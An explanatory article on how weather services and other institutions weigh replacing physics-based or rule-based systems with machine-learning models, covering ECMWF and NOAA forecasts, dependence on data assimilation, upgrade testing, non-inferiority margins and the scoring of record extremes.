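# How institutions decide to replace physics-based and rule-based systems with machine learning

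## Mechanistic systems, learned systems and what retiring one means

Weather services, hospitals, aircraft makers and banks all rely on software that turns measurements into a forecast, a warning or a decision. For decades, people specified how that software should behave. Physicists supplied the equations of a weather model, and engineers wrote the rules of a cockpit alarm. Software built this way is a *mechanistic system*. A *learned system* gets its behaviour from data. Its designers choose a flexible mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and a training procedure changes those values until the function's outputs match past examples.

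In several fields, learned systems now score as well as or better than mechanistic ones and usually cost far less to run. An institution that already has a working mechanistic system must decide what to do with it. Weather forecasting is the best-documented case because public weather services announce each change of model to their users.

### How each kind works

Both kinds of weather model start from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called the *analysis*. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body with 35 member and co-operating states, produces its analysis by *data assimilation*. This process combines observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with an earlier short-range forecast (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026).

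A physics-based model then divides the atmosphere into cells, about 9 km across in ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Each cell holds values for temperature, wind, pressure and humidity. The equations of fluid motion and heat give the rate at which each value is changing, and the computer applies that rate for a short time step, then starts again from the result. Real models use more elaborate schemes, but with *x* for the state of the atmosphere and *F* for the written equations, the idea is:

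x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt · F(x(t))

A ten-day forecast takes 1,440 steps of ten minutes each. Some processes, such as the updraught in a thunderstorm, are smaller than a grid cell, so modellers approximate them with formulas called parametrizations and tune the constants against observations. A physics-based model is therefore partly fitted to data, but people chose the form of every formula and can read it.

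ECMWF's learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), has no such formulas. In a briefing for forecast users, ECMWF (2026) described a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and outputs the state six hours ahead:

x(t + 6h) = G(x(t), x(t − 6h))

ECMWF's network forecasts six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes forty steps. ECMWF first trains the network to forecast a single step. Small errors grow when each forecast becomes the input to the next, so in the second stage the network runs on its own outputs, and training reduces the error at every range up to 72 hours.

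The examples for such training come mostly from *reanalysis*, a record of several decades of past weather that a centre rebuilds with one fixed physics-based model. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) shortened the process by starting from GraphCast, a learned model by Google DeepMind, and training it further on NOAA's own analyses, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. The result is the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS), the learned counterpart of NOAA's physics-based Global Forecast System (GFS). When NOAA launched AIGFS, Daryl Kleist of its Environmental Modeling Center told CBS News that much of the gain in skill came from this training on analyses, many of them from the older numerical systems. A good part of the learned model's quality therefore comes from the kind of system it might replace.

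Developers also repair the two kinds of model differently. They look for a faulty formula in a physics-based model, but can change a learned model's training objective and train it again. The first version of AIGFS predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than the GFS but their intensity worse, probably partly because it was trained to minimize mean squared error. If a storm might arrive in either of two places, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is a weak smear across both. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) announced an upgraded version trained with a different error measure and four more years of analyses. The agency reports that the upgrade improved intensity forecasts and reduced the blurring.

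Other mechanistic systems consist of rules and contain hardly any physics. TCAS II, the collision alarm on airliners, estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance to a nearby aircraft by the speed at which the two are closing. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, if that time falls below 25 seconds and the aircraft are also converging in height, the alarm sounds an instruction to climb or descend. Engineers chose other thresholds for other altitudes. To build a learned alarm, developers would collect many encounters, label each one as dangerous or harmless, and train a network to reproduce the labels, so no line of the resulting system would state the threshold.

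### What each kind offers the institution that runs it

An institution can trace why a written rule produced a particular result. After a near miss between aircraft, an investigator can repeat the calculation from the recorded positions and say exactly why the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, gave no alarm. The system's limits are equally clear, and pilots know that it cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

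Physics-based weather models have the same advantage, but to a lesser degree. Shipway, Bain and colleagues (2026), in *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate*, a paper from the UK Met Office, argue that these models earn trust because they rest on well-understood principles and produce diagnostics that people can check for consistency. But a global model is a very large program, and specialists may need a long time to find which formula spoiled a given forecast. Physics-based models have a firmer advantage in unfamiliar weather. The equations of motion hold in a storm stronger than any on record, even if the tuned parametrizations may not. Shipway and colleagues consider the accuracy of learned models outside their training data uncertain.

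Physics-based models also still produce more detailed and complete output. In *Hybrid NWP-AI at MétéoFrance*, Chabot, Bouyssel and colleagues at the French weather service credit their physics-based model, ARPEGE, with fine detail, physical consistency, hourly output and the full set of variables. The learned model they compare it with is better at large-scale patterns, but its output is smoother and coarser, with fewer variables. Public confidence also matters. In a Met Office survey covered by TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather*, 11% of people were "very confident" in machine-learned forecasts, compared with 30% for the established methods.

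Learned systems run faster and use less computing and energy than physics-based ones. One 16-day AIGFS forecast uses 0.3% of the computing that the GFS needs and finishes in about 40 minutes. NOAA's learned *ensemble*, a set of slightly varied forecasts that together express uncertainty, needs 9% of the computing of the physics-based one. When AIFS entered service, ECMWF (2025) estimated that it reduced energy use per forecast by a factor of roughly 1,000.

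These figures need two corrections. First, they leave out training, as Kleist told CBS News. This matters little for a service that forecasts every day. In *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models*, Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues (2026) estimate that training uses considerably more energy than one physics-based forecast, but that the savings in use soon make up for it. Second, the figures need adjusting for resolution. AIFS started with a grid spacing of 28 km, against 9 km for the IFS. Doubling the horizontal resolution of a physics-based model multiplies its computing by about eight, according to Shipway and colleagues, so a 28 km version of the IFS would need only about a thirtieth of the computing. If ECMWF's factor of 1,000 compares the two systems as they run, a large part of it comes from the coarser grid. The remaining factor of about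 thirty is still enormous by the standards of the field.

ECMWF reported accuracy gains of up to 20% over physics-based models, including for cyclone tracks, and its researchers have since compared the improvement to ten years of ordinary research and development. NOAA's claims are less clear. Its announcement, carried by insideHPC, says in one place that the learned ensemble adds 18 to 24 hours of useful forecast and in another that its skill is "comparable" to the old ensemble's. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (Dueben, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores for global learned models are now improving more slowly after the initial surge.

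### Four outcomes that people confuse

The claim that AI is "replacing" a weather model can mean four things, which differ in what happens to the old system.

An institution may run the learned system alongside the mechanistic one, issuing forecasts from both and letting users choose between them, as ECMWF and NOAA do. This saves no computing. NOAA still does every GFS run, and AIGFS adds 0.3% to the computing that the GFS uses. Running both may also double the work of development and maintenance, and it requires two kinds of hardware, since learned models run best on graphics processors and physics-based models have mostly relied on conventional processors.

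A learned system may instead replace one component of an existing model. A neural network can take over from the formula in a single parametrization, such as the one for cloud, while the rest of the model still solves equations. NOAA's modelling office plans work of this sort, both to improve accuracy and to speed up the calculations that take the most computing time (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Office of Modeling and Development (OMD) AI/ML Modeling Strategy (2026-2031)*).

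In the third outcome, the old system stays whole and becomes part of a *hybrid system*, which combines mechanistic and learned parts to produce one output. NOAA's hybrid ensemble pools 31 physics-based forecasts with 31 learned ones, and in the agency's tests it outperformed either set alone on most measures. Another method, nudging, starts with a learned model that predicts the broad pattern of winds and temperatures. The physics-based model then works out the detail while being gently corrected towards that pattern. Shipway and colleagues show that nudging improved the forecast track of Typhoon Ampil while preserving the storm's predicted structure and intensity. Météo-France is working on the same technique, and *Bridging Physics and Machine Learning to Enhance Weather Forecasting at ECCC* (Diaconescu, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental Canadian version.

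The meaning of "hybrid" varies. Shipway and colleagues reserve it for systems in which physics and machine learning work together to produce a predicted state, including those where machine learning replaces a parametrization. They class mixed ensembles as "augmented". Nudged forecasts and mixed ensembles both need the old model to keep running, so it can't be retired while they are in use. If the hybrid scores best, as NOAA's does, its scores are a reason not to switch anything off.

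*Retirement* means that nobody uses or maintains the old system. NOAA retired the NAM, a regional physics-based model, in the autumn of 2026, but replaced it with another physics-based model, the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (Wulfeck, 2026, *NOAA shuts down longtime and at times controversial model*). Retirement is also harder when the new system depends on the old one. AIFS starts from the analysis, which depends on a short physics-based forecast, so ECMWF would still have to run and maintain the IFS even if it stopped publishing IFS forecasts.

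### Whether any weather service has switched off its global physics model

As of early December 2026, none of six leading weather centres had retired its main global physics-based model. The six are NOAA, ECMWF, the Met Office, Météo-France, the German weather service (DWD) and Canada's weather service. This finding does not cover Japan, China, South Korea, India or Australia, which also run global models.

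Official statements also indicate that agencies plan to keep their physics-based models. A National Weather Service spokesperson told CBS News that NOAA does not intend the learned models to replace the traditional ones. DKKV (2026), the German committee for disaster preparedness, carried a DWD announcement in which the learned model AICON complements the physics-based ICON, the "Herzstück" (heart) of the forecasting system. Such statements are easy to make, and agencies have obvious reasons to reassure their users, so spending is better evidence that they do not expect to drop these models soon. NOAA is moving the GFS and its ensemble to commercial cloud computers through early 2027, and Jordan (2026), in testimony to Congress, described plans for a new dynamical core, the part of the model that solves the equations of motion. Météo-France is buying supercomputers under a contract that runs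 to 2033 and requires them to support physics-based and AI systems together, according to Meteorological Technology International.

ECMWF upgraded the IFS and AIFS on the same day in May 2026. The models it discontinued then were learned models from outside developers (ECMWF, 2026). ECMWF's briefing for users that spring described standalone learned systems as "not yet operationally proven", and Snell (2026) reports in *AIFS-SUBS* that the centre's learned forecasts for up to six weeks ahead were still experimental in December. The centre is also testing networks that forecast directly from observations, without an analysis. Success in these tests would remove the main technical obstacle to retiring the IFS.

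### Who decides, and in what order

In weather forecasting, the operator decides on changes to its own systems. The National Weather Service upgraded AIGFS in July on its own authority, without needing outside approval, and notified users on the afternoon the upgrade took effect.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration must authorise medical imaging software before a company can sell it, and each hospital then chooses whether to use it. The agency has authorised well over a thousand AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology. Radiologists generally work with these devices and remain responsible for the reading, so the question of replacement is often more about a person's task than an older program.

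Aviation has moved least toward machine learning. Hand-written logic still runs the safety-critical functions of airliners, and the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency must accept the evidence for any learned component before it flies. The standards for that evidence are still in development.

Banks largely decide for themselves whether to replace a system, under government supervision. A validation team independent of the developers reviews each important model, and supervisors examine how well the bank does this. Supervisors must usually approve models that set a bank's required capital before the bank uses them. Learned models are common in fraud detection. Banks still use hand-written rules to monitor suspicious transactions. They also still use simple points-based scorecards in lending, partly because US lenders must give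 a rejected applicant the main reasons.

The work follows roughly this order, whoever makes the final decision. An institution that plans to keep both systems permanently can stop before the last step.

1. Find out which products, people and other systems depend on the old system.
2. Set the test that the learned system must pass, before anyone sees the results.
3. Run both systems on the same live inputs and compare their outputs, a practice known as *parallel running*.
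4. Obtain whatever approval the law requires, such as certification for an aircraft component or clearance for imaging software.
5. Settle who is liable for harm during the change and after it.
6. Keep staff able to do the work when the learned system is unavailable.
7. Switch off the old system, with a *fallback*, an older or simpler system that can take over if the new one fails.

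## Finding out what depends on the old system

An institution starts with an inventory of what depends on the old system, because it can't judge the consequences of switching the system off until it knows what else would stop working. Direct users are the easiest to find. Other programs that read the system's output are harder to trace, especially when another organisation runs them. The machine learning replacement may also depend on the old system for its inputs or training examples.

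Many forecasts and datasets depend on physics-based weather systems. NOAA's physics-based Global Data Assimilation System (GDAS) produces the analysis for the GFS. It also supplies starting conditions, or conditions at the edges of a region, to several other forecast systems, including NOAA's physics-based ensemble (Thomas, 2025, *Overview of GFSv17*). ECMWF's IFS underlies the air-quality and greenhouse-gas forecasts of the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service, a European Union programme. Climate researchers and planners of wind and solar farms rely on reanalyses made with physics-based models. Many of these researchers and planners never open a daily forecast, so a survey of forecast users would miss them.

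### Where a learned forecast needs the physics-based model

A weather forecast begins with observations, which are incomplete and often indirect. A satellite measures radiation, for example, and someone has to work out which temperatures and humidities would have produced it. ECMWF does this with a method of data assimilation called 4D-Var, which searches for the state of the atmosphere that best fits both the latest observations and the previous short forecast. In simplified form, it looks for the state *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

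J(x) = |x − x_b|² / σ_b² + Σ |y_i − H(M_i(x))|² / σ_o²

Here *x_b* is the previous short forecast and *y_i* is one observation. *M_i* is the physics-based model, run forward from *x* to the time of that observation. *H* converts the model's temperatures and humidities into the reading the instrument would have given. The two σ values are the expected errors of the short forecast and of the observations. The calculation therefore uses the physics-based model twice, once to produce *x_b* and again as *M_i*.

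The learned model takes over only after the old system has produced the analysis, which gives the forecast its starting conditions. In *AI-Direct Observation Prediction*, an ECMWF presentation, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues (2026) state that the operational AIFS "still has a hard dependency on 4D-Var". NOAA's learned forecasts also need an analysis. The agency's study *GFS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction* (2025) credits GDAS with the starting conditions that make real-time learned forecasts possible.

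A learned model also depends on the physics-based system for its training data. ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, comes from the version of the IFS that was in service in 2016, and developers usually train a global learned model on about 40 years of it. Many then add *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training on recent operational analyses, because these differ from ERA5 and the model will start from them in daily use. ECMWF fine-tuned AIFS v1.1 on seven years of operational analyses. Centres also often score forecasts against an analysis, so the physics-based system supplies part of the data used to judge the learned model.

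| Point in the chain | What the physics-based system supplies | When the learned model needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Data assimilation | The previous short forecast and the model that fits it to observations | Every cycle |
| Start of the forecast | The analysis | Every forecast |
| Training | Decades of reanalysis | Each time developers train from scratch |
| Fine-tuning | Several years of recent analyses | Each new version |
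| Scoring | An analysis to compare forecasts with | Continuously |

Some of these needs are more urgent than others. If the IFS stopped tonight, AIFS would have no new analysis to start from tomorrow. Canada's hybrid system runs the country's own physics-based model for every forecast, so it would stop just as quickly without that model. But the existing years of ERA5 would remain usable for training. They would gradually become outdated as the climate changed and new satellites replaced old ones, and someone would have to produce the next years by another method.

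### ECMWF's upgrade experiment

In May 2026 ECMWF replaced version 49r1 of the IFS with version 50r1, which ties the ocean and atmosphere together more closely and represents snow on sea ice better. These changes altered the analysis. *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) reports tests, run before the switch, of how the new analysis affected five learned models. These were AIFS v1.1 and four models from outside developers that ECMWF had been running twice a day as an experiment: GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, Microsoft's Aurora and Nvidia's FourCastNet.

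The test covered 21 January to 20 March 2026. The researchers started each learned model from the new analysis and compared the results with the same model's forecasts from the old one. They scored upper-air forecasts against the analysis each had started from, and surface weather forecasts against weather station reports.

The physics-based forecasts improved at the surface and higher up, but those from the learned models did not. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet performed about as well as before, while GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS v1.1 got worse, GraphCast most of all. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that errors in AIFS v1 forecasts of temperature two metres above the ground rose by up to 20%.

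Some of the damage showed up only in regional results. GraphCast's average bias over the whole northern hemisphere hardly changed, but its six-day forecasts became colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia, and its errors there grew. Ben Bouallègue and his colleagues suspect that the new treatment of sea ice is the cause.

Developers had fine-tuned the three models that got worse but not the two that held steady. Fine-tuning improves a forecast by fitting the network to the characteristics of one analysis, including its systematic errors. When the analysis changes, some of what the network learned no longer applies. Snell describes one such change. ERA5 takes its sea-surface temperatures and sea ice from outside sources, whereas 50r1 updates the ocean and ice together with the atmosphere. Snell therefore presents two versions of ECMWF's learned model for longer ranges. One is fine-tuned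 for operational use, and the other is trained only on ERA5, so its skill does not depend on the current analysis.

Five models are a small sample, and they differ in more than fine-tuning. The upper-air results are also harder to interpret because the reference used for scoring changed along with the starting point. But the surface scores, which are based on station reports, showed a similar though noisier pattern, so the change of reference can't explain the whole decline.

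ECMWF had to retrain AIFS before the upgrade, but had only five months of prototype data from the new system, covering mid-May to September 2024 and December 2024. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two attempts in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*. They first added a final round of training on the prototype data alone. The network either overfitted those months or failed to learn the new analysis properly, depending on how fast they let it change. Mixing the prototype data with several years of older operational analyses worked better, and the resulting model became AIFS v2.

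When both versions started from the new analysis, v2 beat v1.1, but it did not fully fix the problem. Its errors for near-surface temperature in the Arctic were up to 30% larger than those of v1.1 running on the old analysis, with each version scored against its own analysis. Clare and colleagues call the remaining Arctic effect "small" and attribute it to a shortage of winter training data. Chantry and colleagues found the losses less evident when they scored the forecasts against observations, and plan to use more data from the new system for v3.

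ECMWF now has to release its learned ensemble and the IFS together. It told users that it was upgrading both on the same day because the old version of the ensemble performed worse on the new analysis. Organisations outside ECMWF that fine-tune models on its analyses can expect the same problem, and they had less data to prepare with, because the prototype data used for fine-tuning is not available to users, according to *AIFS ENS 2.0*, the technical description ECMWF published with the model.

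NOAA may face a similar problem. The National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-29* (2026) proposes an October upgrade that would link the GFS to models of the ocean and sea ice, refine its grid from 13 km to 9 km and revise GDAS. NOAA fine-tuned AIGFS on GDAS analyses, so it would need to repeat ECMWF's test before making such a change.

### Why ECMWF stopped running the outside models

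ECMWF stopped its real-time runs of all four outside models when 50r1 entered service. The loss of accuracy prompted the decision, although Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet had not lost any. There were also other reasons. Pangu-Weather and Aurora do not forecast rain or snow, and the developers of GraphCast and FourCastNet had moved on to newer models that forecast a range of possible outcomes. National weather services had also begun to publish their own machine-learning forecasts in real time, which gave users other models to compare.

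The charts are no longer on ECMWF's public website, but users have an easy alternative because anyone can still run the models from its open data. Though small, this retirement shows that a learned model can become outdated within a few years if nobody retrains it, even though its code and weights stay the same.

### Outputs the learned model does not produce

A learned model can forecast every variable it covers more accurately than the old system and still omit variables that some users need. Most learned weather models cover only a limited subset of the variables that physics-based systems provide, according to *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, 2026). They also tend to give values every six hours, while the GFS gives them hourly for the first five days and every three hours after that. The shorter intervals matter to anyone who needs to know when a front will pass or a river will peak.

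Developers are adding variables that the learned systems lacked. AIFS v2 introduced 11 wave variables and ECMWF's first learned forecasts of snow cover, and its errors in wave height are about 10% lower than those of the upgraded IFS. But the IFS gained more than 40 ocean and sea-ice variables on the same day (ECMWF, 2026), so the gap in the number of variables between the two systems grew.

Counting the old system's outputs is a poor way to judge their importance, since many may have few users and one may support a warning service. An institution needs to record who uses each output and for what. It can then ask whether the learned model should produce that output, whether someone can calculate it from other outputs, or whether users can do without it.

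### Whether the dependence is temporary

Researchers are trying to remove the physics-based model from each part of the chain. The most cautious approach leaves physics-based assimilation in place and uses machine learning to speed up parts of it. This is largely what outside advisers recommended to NOAA in the NOAA Science Advisory Board's *Transforming NOAA Data Assimilation with Machine Learning* (2026), approved on 10 March. The board judged progress in using machine learning to take in observations "still limited". It made four recommendations:

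- Use machine learning to check and correct observations, and to imitate the slow formulas that convert a model state into satellite readings (*H* in the equation above).
- Fund basic research, train people who know both fields, and shorten the path from research to operations.
- Expand public archives of observations and high-resolution reanalyses, and provide more graphics processors.
- Track progress with a shared scorecard for NOAA, universities and companies, including an annual contest with blind evaluations.

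The third recommendation would add to the physics-based work, at least for now. The board wants a new high-resolution reanalysis reaching back to 2000, so that developers can train and test learned assimilation systems against it. It also warns that learned imitations of *H* often produce noisy estimates of how a reading would change if the atmosphere changed slightly, and assimilation needs those estimates to determine which way to correct the state.

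A bolder approach replaces assimilation with a neural network. *HealDA* (2026) describes a network that turns a short window of observations directly into a global analysis, without a previous forecast. The network is trained to reproduce ERA5, so its training target still comes from a physics-based model.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FuXiWeather2*, went further and built a learned system that runs its own cycle. One network, *A*, combines observations *y* with the previous short forecast to make an analysis *x_a*. A second network, *F*, uses the two latest analyses to make the next short forecast:

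x_a(t) = A(x_b(t), y(t))

x_b(t + 6h) = F(x_a(t − 6h), x_a(t))

The researchers tested the cycle on past observations, starting on 20 June 2023. They gave it ten days to settle, then scored a full year of forecasts. They compared 69 variables at 40 forecast ranges with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, and FuXiWeather2 had the smaller error in 91% of cases. Its forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern stayed useful for 9.75 days, against 9.25 for HRES. Across 73 tropical cyclones, its average track error was 133 km after three days and 283 km after five, compared with 167 km and 348 km for HRES. FuXiWeather2's errors were therefore about 20% and 19% smaller. The paper gives 25% and 23% because it divides the differences by FuXiWeather2's errors instead of HRES's larger ones.

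The 91% figure comes from scoring each system against its own analysis, which may favour a system whose analyses are smooth and easy to predict. With ERA5 as the reference, the share fell to 85%, but ERA5 is not neutral either, because the networks trained on it. Better evidence comes from commercial satellite measurements that none of the compared systems had used. Against these, FuXiWeather2's analysis had smaller errors than those of ERA5, HRES and the GFS below roughly 9 km. Above that height, its analyses are still less accurate than HRES's. Its grid is also coarser, at 25 km against 9 km, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that its smoother forecasts understate extreme events.

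In daily use, FuXiWeather2 needs no physics-based forecast or analysis, but its training used a lot of physics-based data. The forecasting network learned from 37 years of ERA5, and the assimilation network first learned to reproduce ERA5. Later training also compared the output with real measurements, but this comparison had a weight of at most 0.2, against 1 for ERA5. For three kinds of satellite instrument, the researchers filled gaps in the record with readings simulated from ERA5 using physical formulas.

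ECMWF's GraphDOP does not use reanalysis. It learns to predict the next 12 hours of observations from the previous 12. One reason to try this is that the ERA5 reanalysis used less than 5% of the available observations, according to Boucher and colleagues. *AI-DOP*, by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, compares GraphDOP with the IFS at the same resolution for June 2022. In the northern hemisphere, GraphDOP's error for near-surface temperature started at 1.8 °C, against 2.4 °C for the IFS, and remained lower until the fourth day. Its error for near-surface wind was lower for ten days. Higher in the atmosphere, the two were about equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the IFS was better. Errors were larger in winter. ECMWF now runs a prototype every day, but the team is still working out how to handle the loss of an instrument or the arrival of a new satellite.

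*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ObsCast, a regional system from Microsoft that uses no physics-based model data in training or in use. Over the United States, it beat NOAA's detailed short-range model on most surface measures. But it forecasts only five variables, over land, up to 18 hours ahead. Later in the forecast, its errors grew along the northern border, because it lacked the continuous information about weather arriving from Canada that a global model normally supplies.

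Learned systems may eventually produce the training archive too. *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* (2026) reports that ECMWF's physics-based reanalysis covers six to nine days of past weather per day of computing. At that rate, a single run through 40 years would take roughly four to seven years. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that an ECMWF prototype trained directly on observations reconstructed 42 years of weather in one working day. The prototype used a coarse grid of about 112 km, understated hurricane intensity and made dry regions too humid. ECMWF still regards its physics-based reanalyses as the foundation for training. Pappenberger's *Creating new possibilities* announced that ECMWF has begun producing the next one, ERA6.

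Forecasting systems will therefore probably stop needing daily physics-based analyses before they stop needing physics-based training data. FuXiWeather2 has already run without the daily analyses for a year of past weather, but the systems that use neither still perform worse in the upper air or cover much less. Shipway and colleagues warn that a system relying on observations alone would be vulnerable to interruptions, recalibrated instruments and upgrades to the observing network.

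### An inventory checklist

Institutions outside weather forecasting can have the same hidden dependence. If a bank's investigators examine only the transactions that its written rules flag, those rules decide which examples a learned replacement can train on. Before setting a test for the new system, an institution should be able to answer these questions:

1. Who uses each output of the old system, including archives and free data that people take without registering?
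2. Which other systems read those outputs, and who runs them?
3. What does the old system calculate that the learned system needs every day, and which staff keep that calculation working?
4. Which training examples, labels and scoring references came from the old system, and who will produce new ones?
5. Which variables, time steps and levels of detail would disappear, and who would notice?
6. How does the learned system perform when the old one changes, and how early can its developers get test data?
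7. If a research project promises to remove a dependence, what does that project still take from the old system?

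## Setting the test the learned system must pass

Once an institution knows who depends on the old system, it has to decide how well the learned one must perform for those people. It needs a standard, such as "better than the old system" or "not much worse", and a score, which is a number that summarizes each system's performance. Either choice can decide in advance whether the learned system passes. In 2026, researchers studying record-breaking weather reached opposite conclusions about learned models, largely because they scored them differently.

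### Superior, equivalent or non-inferior

Statisticians distinguish three standards. Let *d* be the new system's score minus the old one's, with higher scores better, and let the margin *m* be the largest difference the institution will tolerate. A test covers a limited number of cases, so the measured *d* needs a 95% interval, a range of true differences that fit the results reasonably well.

| Standard | What the test must show | Condition on the 95% interval for *d* |
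|---|---|---|
| Superiority | The new system is better | All of it lies above 0 |
| Equivalence | The two differ by less than *m* in either direction | All of it lies between −*m* and +*m* |
| Non-inferiority | The new system is worse by less than *m*, if it is worse at all | All of it lies above −*m* |

An institution has good reason to demand superiority when switching is expensive and better accuracy is the only benefit. Non-inferiority makes sense when the institution expects some other benefit. A weather service that can make a forecast with 0.3% of the computing may accept a small loss of accuracy, and some screening trials of medical imaging software test for non-inferiority because the software saves radiologists' time. Equivalence makes sense when people have tuned their own systems to the old output, because even an improvement can disrupt those systems, as ECMWF's new analysis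 disrupted GraphCast.

Suppose a bank has 200 payments that it knows were fraudulent, and it runs its written rules and a learned system on all of them. The bank will accept the learned system if it finds at most 5 percentage points fewer. The rules find 160 payments and the learned system finds 158, so *d* is −1 point. Both systems find 148 of the payments, 10 are found only by the learned system, 12 only by the rules, and 30 by neither. With *b* = 10, *c* = 12 and *n* = 200, the standard error of the difference is:

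SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √21.98 / 200 ≈ 2.3 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of *d*, from about −5.6 to +3.6 points. Its lower end is below −5, so the learned system fails. If the bank had tested 400 payments and every count had doubled, the interval would run from about −4.2 to +2.2 points, and the system would pass.

| Payments tested | 95% interval | Superior? | Equivalent within 5 points? | Non-inferior by 5 points? |
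|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −5.6 to +3.6 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| 400 | −4.2 to +2.2 | Not shown | Yes | Yes |

The smaller test does not rule out a loss larger than the bank said it would accept, but neither does it show that the learned system is worse. Its interval also includes zero, so a careless analyst could report "no significant difference" and treat the systems as equal. A test of 20 payments would nearly always give that result, which is why tests of equivalence and non-inferiority need a margin.

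Running both systems on the same payments narrowed the interval. If the bank had tried each system on a different set of 200 payments, with the same success rates, the interval would have extended down to about −8.9 points, because part of the difference between the systems would have come from one set being harder than the other.

The bank must set the margin before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to choose one that the system passes. A margin of 6 points would have turned the failure at 200 payments into a pass, and someone could easily have argued that it was reasonable. The bank should base the margin on the consequences of missing more fraud. If it sees 10,000 fraudulent payments a year, a 5-point drop could mean missing 500 more, and the bank can ask whether the savings would justify that. To prevent slow decline, it should compare each new version with the original system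 as well as with its predecessor. Otherwise, five successive versions could each score one point lower than the last and still pass.

The same discipline applies to the choice of score and the number of cases. If an institution compares two equally good systems on 20 independent scores, the chance that at least one score shows a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level is about 64%. Adding cases until the system passes also raises the chance of approving a bad one, unless the test accounts for checking the results repeatedly, as the sequential test used for a chess engine does. How many cases an institution can collect depends on how long it runs both systems live.

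The bank's test is also flawed because it contains only fraudulent payments, so a system that flagged every payment as fraud would find all 200. Weather researchers argued about a version of this problem for much of 2026.

### The case that physics-based models win on records

Record-breaking weather is a natural worst case for a learned model, because it falls outside what a place saw in the roughly 40 years of weather the model learned from. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each grid cell and calendar month, then looked for later values over land that went beyond those limits. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, counting each grid cell and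 time separately.

One study compared ECMWF's physics-based HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. All four issue a single forecast rather than a range of possibilities. Over all cases in 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smaller error at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest in the first few days. A test on 2018 showed the same pattern.

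The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The models forecast hot records too cool and cold records too warm, as if their output had soft limits near the most extreme values in their training data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation, and expected learned ensembles to share it because those ensembles train on the same data. KIT's press release on the study, *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), recommended running both kinds of model in parallel and quoted Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, as saying that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

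The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. It covers two years, leaves out rain because ERA5's rainfall is unreliable, and may count one heatwave many times across neighbouring cells. The main comparison scored the learned models against ERA5 but HRES against its own analysis. When the researchers scored versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather built for operational use against the same analysis as HRES, HRES still performed better. The more serious objection is that the study measured errors only where a record had occurred.

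### The forecaster's dilemma

Imagine a town where the temperature is 40 °C one day in ten and 30 °C on all the others, and nobody can tell in advance which kind of day is coming. One forecaster always predicts the average, 31. On hot days this forecast is 9 degrees out, for a squared error of 81, and on other days it is 1 degree out. The mean squared error is:

0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9

Another forecaster always predicts 40, which is exactly right on hot days and 10 degrees off on the rest. The mean squared error over all days is 0.9 × 100 = 90, ten times the first forecaster's. If the town scores only the hot days, the second forecaster has an error of 0 and the first has 81.

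*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named this problem and showed that when forecasts are judged only on extreme outcomes, even the best possible forecast can lose to a worse one. In its simulation, one forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all cases, the first forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that a forecaster who expects scrutiny only after disasters gains by exaggerating their probability, since nobody checks the false alarms.

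The town example also shows why the dilemma disadvantages learned models in particular. Developers trained many of them to minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the average outcome. In the town, the average is 31, a temperature that never occurs. Such a model will understate nearly every extreme, and by more as the extreme grows, even if it has learned everything there is to learn. HRES computes one possible course of the weather, so it sometimes forecasts 40, whether or not 40 then occurs. The growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found could therefore come from averaging, from a failure to extrapolate, or from both.

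The researchers knew of the dilemma and added two checks. They plotted the share of records each model caught against the share of its record forecasts that came true, so that false alarms counted against it. They also compared the operational GraphCast with HRES in cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES did better on both checks. These results make it harder to dismiss the finding as purely an artefact of case selection, although an average of possible outcomes and a single simulated course of the weather are still different kinds of forecast.

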